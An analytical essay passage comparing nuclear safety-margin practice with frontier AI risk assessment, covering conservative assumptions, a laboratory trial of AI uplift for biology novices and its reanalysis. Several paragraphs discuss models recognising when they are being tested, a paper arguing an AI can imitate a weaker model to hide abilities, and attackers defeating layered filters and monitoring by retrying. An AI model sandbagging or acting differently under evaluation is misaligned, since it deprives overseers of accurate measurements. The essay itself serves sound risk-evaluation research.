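The second of these corresponds to errors in the code and inputs of a reactor analysis, and the third to systems availability. The first resembles the ageing of a plant, though less closely. Analysts account for ageing by assuming the worst conditions expected over the plant's lifetime. But a plant ages slowly and in ways engineers have seen before, whereas better tools or prompts can make an AI more capable soon after its release.

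The code of practice requires the margin to be appropriate for the risk but doesn't specify its size. In a report to the EU's AI Office, developers must describe the margin, explain why they consider the risk acceptable, and list the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. The last requirement resembles the IAEA's advice to look for cliff edges. Developers also need a wide enough margin if they want to treat a new AI as no riskier than an older one, because they may know too little about the older one or may have measured either one badly.

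A margin and a conservative assumption can cover the same uncertainty twice. Evaluators who credit safeguards at the failure rate from tests need an additional allowance for users who get around them, but evaluators who assume that no safeguards work don't. The same applies to the user's skill. The code of practice requires evaluators to at least match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the AI, which is a realistic choice. If a developer instead assumes a much more skilled user, that assumption already covers part of the uncertainty the margin is meant to cover.

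*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) treats safety margins and conservative assumptions as partly interchangeable. It defines the margin as the gap between the current AI and a plausible version with dangerous abilities, including abilities that come from tools built around the AI. It notes that engineers use safety factors of four or more for fasteners on critical structures, and that conservative worst-case assumptions can help manage a lower factor.

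A safety factor needs a scale with meaningful ratios. A bolt with a factor of four can carry four times its expected load, but an AI that solves 20% of a set of hacking tasks is not a quarter as dangerous as one that solves 80%. Time horizons are measured in hours, so their ratios are meaningful. However, depending on the scoring rule, METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed by a factor of about 24, which is larger than most safety factors.

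Company frameworks leave the size of the margin largely to the company's judgement. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the EU code of practice and a California law, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained its foundation. The test in the Preparedness Framework is whether safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, with no numerical threshold. According to the commentary on the 2025 version, the framework does not describe its ability tests in detail, so outsiders cannot tell from it how pessimistic those tests are.

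According to Constantin, OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026. In November the company said it had introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It was also holding back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, until the model could meet the company's safety standards. Requiring stronger evidence could work like a wider margin, but nobody can compare that margin with the one under the earlier rules.

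Smaller developers may copy their wording from a template. METR (2025) offers one that draws mainly on the EU code of practice and includes the requirement for appropriate safety margins. METR says it does not consider the template state of the art or believe it reduces risks to acceptable levels.

### Ten attempts a year

An invented example shows how much the choice of conservative parts can matter. Suppose a developer wants to estimate how many additional successful cyberattacks its AI would cause each year. Attackers try to use the AI in 10 attacks a year. If the AI helps, it raises the chance that an attack succeeds by 2 percentage points. The safeguards fail to stop the AI from helping in 10% of cases. The best estimate is then

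$$10 \times 0.02 \times 0.10 = 0.02$$

additional successful attacks a year, or one in 50 years. The conservative values are 30 attempts, 6 percentage points and safeguards that always fail.

| Choice | Attempts a year | Added chance of success | Safeguards fail | Additional successful attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimates throughout | 10 | 2% | 10% | 0.02 |
| Conservative inputs, safeguards credited | 30 | 6% | 10% | 0.18 |
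| Best-estimate inputs, no credit for safeguards | 10 | 2% | 100% | 0.2 |
| Conservative throughout | 30 | 6% | 100% | 1.8 |

The first row corresponds to Option 4 and the last to Option 2, with the multiplication serving as the realistic code. If the developer's limit were 0.5 additional attacks a year, the AI would pass in the first three rows and fail in the last.

The results differ by a factor of 90 because the conservative values are 3, 3 and 10 times the best estimates, and the model multiplies them together. Raising the attempts from 10 to 30 adds only 0.04 attacks a year if the other two values are best estimates, but 1.2 if they are conservative. In the invented reactor accident, the allowances for the two inputs were added, so the effect of each did not depend on the other. Multiplying factors is common in AI risk models. Touzet and colleagues describe one proposal that multiplies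 the probabilities that a dangerous ability exists, that someone misuses it and that harm follows.

Sampling limits the compounding, as it does under Option 3. Keep the safeguards at 100% failure, and suppose that the attempts and the added chance of success are independent and follow lognormal distributions, which suit quantities that vary by multiples. Take the best estimates as medians and the conservative values as 95th percentiles. The 95th percentile of the result is then

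$$0.2 \times 3^{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.95$$

attacks a year. This is about half of the 1.8 that comes from fixing both inputs at their own 95th percentiles, a value that the result would exceed only 1% of the time. The gap grows with the number of factors. The ransomware model has ten, and if each conservative value were three times its best estimate, fixing all of them would multiply the result by 59,049, while sampling would put the 95th percentile at about 32 times the median. In practice the first number would be smaller, because probabilities can't exceed 100%.

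Multiplying the medians of the same distributions gives 0.2 attacks a year, but the mean is about 0.31 because a product of lognormal quantities has a long upper tail. A developer who used the product of the medians as the best estimate would understate the expected number of attacks by about a third. Murray and colleagues avoid a related mistake by sampling from each expert's whole distribution instead of multiplying the experts' best guesses.

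The 0.95 depends on the two inputs being independent. If the AI helps skilled attackers most and those attackers also make the most attempts, the inputs would tend to be high together. If the inputs always rose and fell together, the 95th percentile would be 1.8, the same as with both fixed.

A developer could also make the less severe assumption that only one safeguard fails. Suppose that the 10% failure rate comes from two independent layers, a filter that lets through 25% of dangerous requests and monitoring that misses 40% of those. If the filter fails completely, only the monitoring remains, and the estimate is 10 × 0.02 × 0.40, or 0.08 attacks a year. If the monitoring fails instead, the estimate is 0.05, so losing the filter is the worst single failure. The 0.08 estimate is four times the best estimate and less than half the estimate with no safeguards. It would be too optimistic if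 one trick defeated both layers, just as a flood can disable every diesel generator at a plant.

The 10% failure rate depends on what counts as an attempt. If the rate applies to a single request and a blocked attacker can try again, ten independent tries give a 65% chance of getting through at least once. The estimate would then rise from 0.02 to 0.13 attacks a year without any conservative assumption.

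## Does the case for mixed analysis carry over to AI?

The developer in the invented example knew how much its AI added to an attacker's chance of success. Real developers have much less to go on. Reactor analysts can defend a mixture of realistic and conservative choices because they have five things:

- experiments that show how far the code's results are from reality
- a known unfavourable direction for each input
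- documented ranges for the inputs
- a criterion that lies some way below the point of failure
- a reviewer who took no part in the analysis

AI evaluators have some version of each, and the gaps limit which of the IAEA's options they could justify.

### Checking the harm model against an experiment

The AI counterpart of a reactor code is the harm model. In biology, its most doubtful step is inferring what a person can do in a laboratory from an AI model's test scores. In a post for METR (2026), an organiser of a laboratory trial explains why this step became important. While AI models did worse than experts on biology tests, companies could use the scores to help rule out risks. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. Companies could no longer use the scores to rule out much, but the scores also did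 not show that a novice could use the AI to do the experiments.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use both AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on tasks that model how someone might rebuild a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

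The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles). Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%), a difference far too small to be statistically significant. The AI group usually did somewhat better on single tasks. For example, 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the others. In an analysis they had not planned beforehand, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies a novice's success at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with no help and with more than a doubling.

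So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The team planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates it saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the organisation that ran the trial, claims only "some confidence there was not a large effect", which seems about right.

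In nuclear terms, a biology test resembles a separate effect test and the trial resembles an integral effect test in a small facility. Like a small facility, the trial left things out. Participants did not have to obtain materials, equip a laboratory, or link the tasks into one continuous project, which made the work easier than it would be in reality. Other conditions made it harder, since participants worked four hours a day and could not study the tasks at home. According to METR's publication, nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate real effects.

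Even so, the trial showed that gains on computer tests can greatly overstate uplift in the laboratory, which the test scores could not have revealed. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet, and they even outperformed experts. Hong and colleagues measured far less uplift in the laboratory.

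Experts made a similar mistake. In a companion study, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Their prediction for the AI group was about five times the actual figure. This matters for harm models that take their inputs from experts, such as the ransomware model by Murray and colleagues, although cybersecurity experts may predict better or worse than biology experts.

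### How long the check lasts

When developers release a new version of a reactor code, the IAEA wants them to rerun an established set of test cases and explain any significant difference from the old version. AI evaluators can rerun computer-based tests for each new model, but not a trial that takes eight weeks and 153 people. Participants used models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that were current in mid-2025, and four new leading models came out during the trial. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to prepare and run, while companies typically plan to release a model a few days or weeks after finishing it. A METR author therefore proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether the faster tests that companies run on each model can still be trusted.

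The 2025 result is probably already out of date. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reexamined the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. Before assembling anything, participants had to choose the right DNA fragments from a list, which is a purely computational problem. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right ones. But many had also requested wrong fragments, and the notebooks showed that 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Another four used the wrong assembly method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 of them did.

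By the original count, 12 of the 56 people who got past the computational step succeeded (21%), which suggests that lack of hands-on skill was the main obstacle. By the new count, 12 of 29 succeeded (41%), so much of the failure came from choosing the wrong fragments or method. The AI models had often given wrong advice. If all 60 people who requested materials had used a workable combination and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This is an upper estimate, because people who accepted wrong advice may also have been less careful at the bench.

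Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. They write that future studies with more advanced models could find greater uplift, so the 2026 models had apparently not yet been tested in a trial as of November 2026. An evaluator who uses the factor of 1.4 for a current model is like an analyst who applies a code outside the range of its experiments, and the error is likely to be optimistic.

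### Which direction is worse

Reactor analysts need sensitivity runs to find which end of an input's range is unfavourable, but AI evaluators already know that poor elicitation usually understates an AI's ability. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) describes a developer's evaluation as a lower bound on ability, since other people may find better ways to use the model. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, as observing that models that fail a task without tools often succeed with better elicitation.

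A lower bound gives the direction of the error but not its size. An AI that solves 20% of a set of tasks in a developer's tests might solve 25% or 90% with better tools. A reactor analyst who knew only that the emergency water was "at least 20 °C" could not choose a conservative temperature either.

Some of the gap may come from the AI itself. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that a model's rate of recognising that it was in a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental run. An AI can recognise a test without behaving differently, but if it does behave differently, the results can be misleading. Reactor inputs do not have this problem, because a pump does not work differently when engineers are testing it.

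*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that behavioural tests can never put an upper bound on an AI's ability unless the AI cooperates. An AI can imitate a weaker one exactly if it notices every difference its evaluator can notice. The paper predicts that more effort at elicitation would not expose the imitation, but a more discerning evaluator might. If this is correct, the usual response to a low score, trying harder with the same tests, does not work on an AI that is deliberately hiding an ability. The argument shows that such concealment is possible but does not estimate how often it happens.

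Test scores can also be too pessimistic. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that current tests, because of their limitations, can overstate practical performance as well as leave relevant behaviour poorly assessed. The laboratory trial is an example of overstated performance. The direction of the error depends on the question, as it does for pressure in the containment building. A test score probably understates what the AI can do but can overstate what a novice can do with it.

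An evaluator who raises a model's score to allow for poor elicitation, and then assumes that novices get the full benefit of the model's capability, makes two pessimistic assumptions. Using the score without correcting for either poor elicitation or the limits on what novices can use relies on the two errors cancelling out. Checking whether they do requires the size of each, and the trial gives only a rough figure for one kind of user and one generation of models.

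### Who sets the ranges

Reactor analysts take input ranges from the plant's operating rules, technical drawings and pump performance charts, and the IAEA wants someone other than the analysts to check the data. The operator has to keep the emergency water within its permitted temperature range, so the highest permitted temperature is a defensible worst value even without temperature records.

AI evaluators mostly have observations rather than restrictions. Hong and colleagues recorded that their participants averaged 23 questions a day, that 40% never uploaded an image for the AI to analyse, and that total use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the word fragments that AI models process. These are rare data on how novices use AI, but they reveal little about the most capable users. A random group of 77 people has a less than 1% chance of including the one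 user in 10,000 who gets the most out of an AI. The trial also excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, as its research question required.

Other inputs often go unrecorded. *Frontier Lag* argues that a claim about an AI's ability is really a claim about one test set-up if it doesn't describe how the ability was elicited. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that tests may leave out the tools, users and permissions that determine what a deployed system does, and recommends assessing the whole system under its operating conditions.

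A developer that keeps its model on its own servers could set something like operating rules by limiting who has access, how much they use the model and which tools they connect to it, and by monitoring whether users stay within those limits. The worst permitted value would then be a meaningful input. Nobody can enforce such limits on an open-weight model, whose users can add tools and training for as long as they like. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* makes a similar distinction, asking developers of closed models to keep monitoring and developers of open-weight models to do their elicitation testing before release, because they will have no control afterwards. It asks both groups to publish ability as a lower bound and describe how they obtained it.

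### How far the threshold is from harm

The IAEA wants a sufficient margin between each criterion and the physical limit at which a barrier fails. It also wants the conditions in which the criterion applies to be clearly stated, such as how long the fuel has been in the reactor. Regulators can set such a margin for cladding because researchers can heat fuel rods until they break.

AI developers usually set their thresholds from their own harm models. To know how much margin a threshold leaves, they would have to know how much uplift leads to serious harm, but Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus even on what counts as meaningful uplift for novices. The evidence is largely judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters linked a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial to a doubling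 of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their forecasts moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and each other's answers. That shows agreement, but these forecasters came from a group that had expected much higher completion rates than the trial found.

The two margins from the start of the reactor analysis can also describe the old practice of comparing AI with experts. The criterion *C* was expert performance on a biology test, and the failure point *F* was the model ability at which novices become dangerous. Mid-2025 models passed *C*, and the trial suggests that they had not reached *F*, at least for novices working alone. So there was a margin between *C* and *F*, but nobody could estimate it until models had passed *C*. A developer now has to choose a new threshold somewhere above expert performance, without knowing how much of the margin is left. *F* could be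 lower for teams of experts, who may need less help, and METR's author expects trials with them to be much harder to run.

Nuclear safety analysis also involves uncertainty about *F*, as the later research on brittle cladding showed. But that uncertainty is smaller, and researchers can reduce it safely by breaking fuel rods in experiments. The closest equivalent for AI evaluators is a trial with substitute tasks.

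### Who checks the result

A plant's operator must have its safety analysis checked before submitting it to the regulator. The IAEA counts the checkers as independent if they took no part in the original analysis, but prefers them to come from a completely separate organisation. The checkers may repeat a calculation from each group of faults, typically the one with the smallest margin, and preferably with a different code. The regulator, which can refuse a licence, then carries out its own review, and the operator may not count that review as part of its own checking.

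Outside checks on AI companies are looser than those on nuclear plants. OpenAI had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. The EU's AI Office can read developers' reasoning in the reports they send it, but this doesn't check their results the way a second calculation would.

The laboratory trial had stronger safeguards against bias, because the researchers registered their main question in advance and judged the samples blind. But one of its two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI developers set up. Each funder had a representative on the advisory board, which authorised publication. Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the study's design or conduct. The finding of "no significant difference" did not obviously result from industry pressure, since most forecasters had expected the opposite.

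The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues shows what independent checking can achieve. Researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND, a research institute, found that about half as many people got past the computational step as the original analysis had assumed. They could find this error only because they had the participants' conversations and notebooks. An outsider who sees only a company's summary of its tests could not find such an error.

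Governments are starting to build more capacity. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, partly to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million. If the lab also reviews these companies' assessments, up to two-thirds of its money could come from the companies it reviews. But a reviewer needs access to the models, and cooperating with the companies may be the quickest way to get it.

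### The argument for assuming the worst

AI evaluators have limited experimental evidence, uncertain ranges and no well-founded threshold, so they seem to be in the situation for which the IAEA still accepts Option 1, the fully conservative approach. Some AI research points the same way. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* calls restricting access to a model "a rational hedge" for a developer that cannot put a limit on what others will get the model to do. *What Lies Beyond Perception* implies that a developer who relies only on behavioural tests to show that a model lacks an ability is assuming that the model cooperates. A developer unwilling to assume this would have to treat the model as if it had the ability.

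The METR author argues that companies should develop safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, since a good filter takes months to build and improves with use. This policy is conservative, but the author also wants policymakers to look at all the evidence and does not recommend assuming the worst everywhere. Hong and colleagues likewise warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

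The nuclear precedent is less clear than it looks, because the IAEA prefers Option 4 for core-melt accidents, where experiments are also scarce, and even allows less validation of the codes. Analysts can treat a molten core realistically partly because they have already shown, with conservative analysis, that the plant survives milder accidents. An AI developer that has not shown anything comparable has a weaker claim to the same leniency.

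Even Option 1 relies on some experiments to show that its code is conservative. Without similar experiments, an AI evaluator can guarantee a conservative result only by making an extreme assumption, such as that every attempt succeeds.

### What an all-conservative assessment would hide

Extreme assumptions tend to give every model the same verdict. Suppose an evaluator in 2025 wanted to know by what factor AI raises a novice's success at a typical laboratory task, and had both the trial and the computer-based study to work from:

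| Treatment of the evidence | Factor |
|---|---|
| Trial's central estimate | 1.4 |
| 95th percentile of the trial's estimate | about 2.4 |
| Upper end of the trial's interval | 2.6 |
| Gain on computer-based tasks, carried over in full | about 4 |

The second row assumes that the uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution, which matches the published figures well. If the limit were a factor of two, the models would pass only in the first row. An evaluator without a laboratory trial can use only the last row, and by that standard any model that performs at expert level on computer-based tests would probably fail. The assessment would then no longer help a company decide which of its models needs the most protection.

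Assuming the worst can also put risks in the wrong order. In this invented comparison, each cell gives the best estimate first and the conservative value second.

| | Well-studied risk | Poorly studied risk |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 10 / 15 | 2 / 20 |
| Added chance of success | 2% / 3% | 1% / 10% |
| Safeguards fail | 10% / 20% | 10% / 100% |
| Additional successful attacks a year | 0.02 / 0.09 | 0.002 / 2 |

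The poorly studied risk is a tenth the size of the other by the best estimates but 22 times larger by the conservative values, entirely because its ranges are wider. A developer that followed the conservative column would put its effort into the risk it knows least about. Some of that effort would be worthwhile if it went into research, since the true values may lie within those wide ranges, but filters and access limits designed for that risk could be largely wasted.

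The ranges are the weakest part of an all-conservative assessment. A reactor analyst who sets the power to 102% can cite a rule, but an AI evaluator who assumes 20 attempts a year could as easily have assumed 200, which would make the result ten times higher. Two evaluators who both claim to be fully conservative could therefore reach opposite decisions about the same model, and neither could show that the other was wrong.

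Too much pessimism has drawbacks for AI as well as for reactors. METR's author points out that safeguards sometimes block legitimate scientific questions, which will matter more as AI becomes more useful in research. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that the limitations of tests create uncertainty but do not prove that a dangerous hidden ability exists. It also holds that uncertainty can weaken control of an AI even if its abilities have not increased, so a developer cannot ignore what it has failed to measure.

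How much pessimism is reasonable may depend on whether the developer can correct a mistake. A METR author accepts relying on quick tests between trials when a release is reversible, because a company can tighten the safeguards on a closed model if a later trial gives a worrying result. A few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. That reasoning fails when the stakes between trials are too high or the company cannot reverse the release. A fully conservative assessment is therefore easiest to defend for open-weight models, which cannot be taken back once released.
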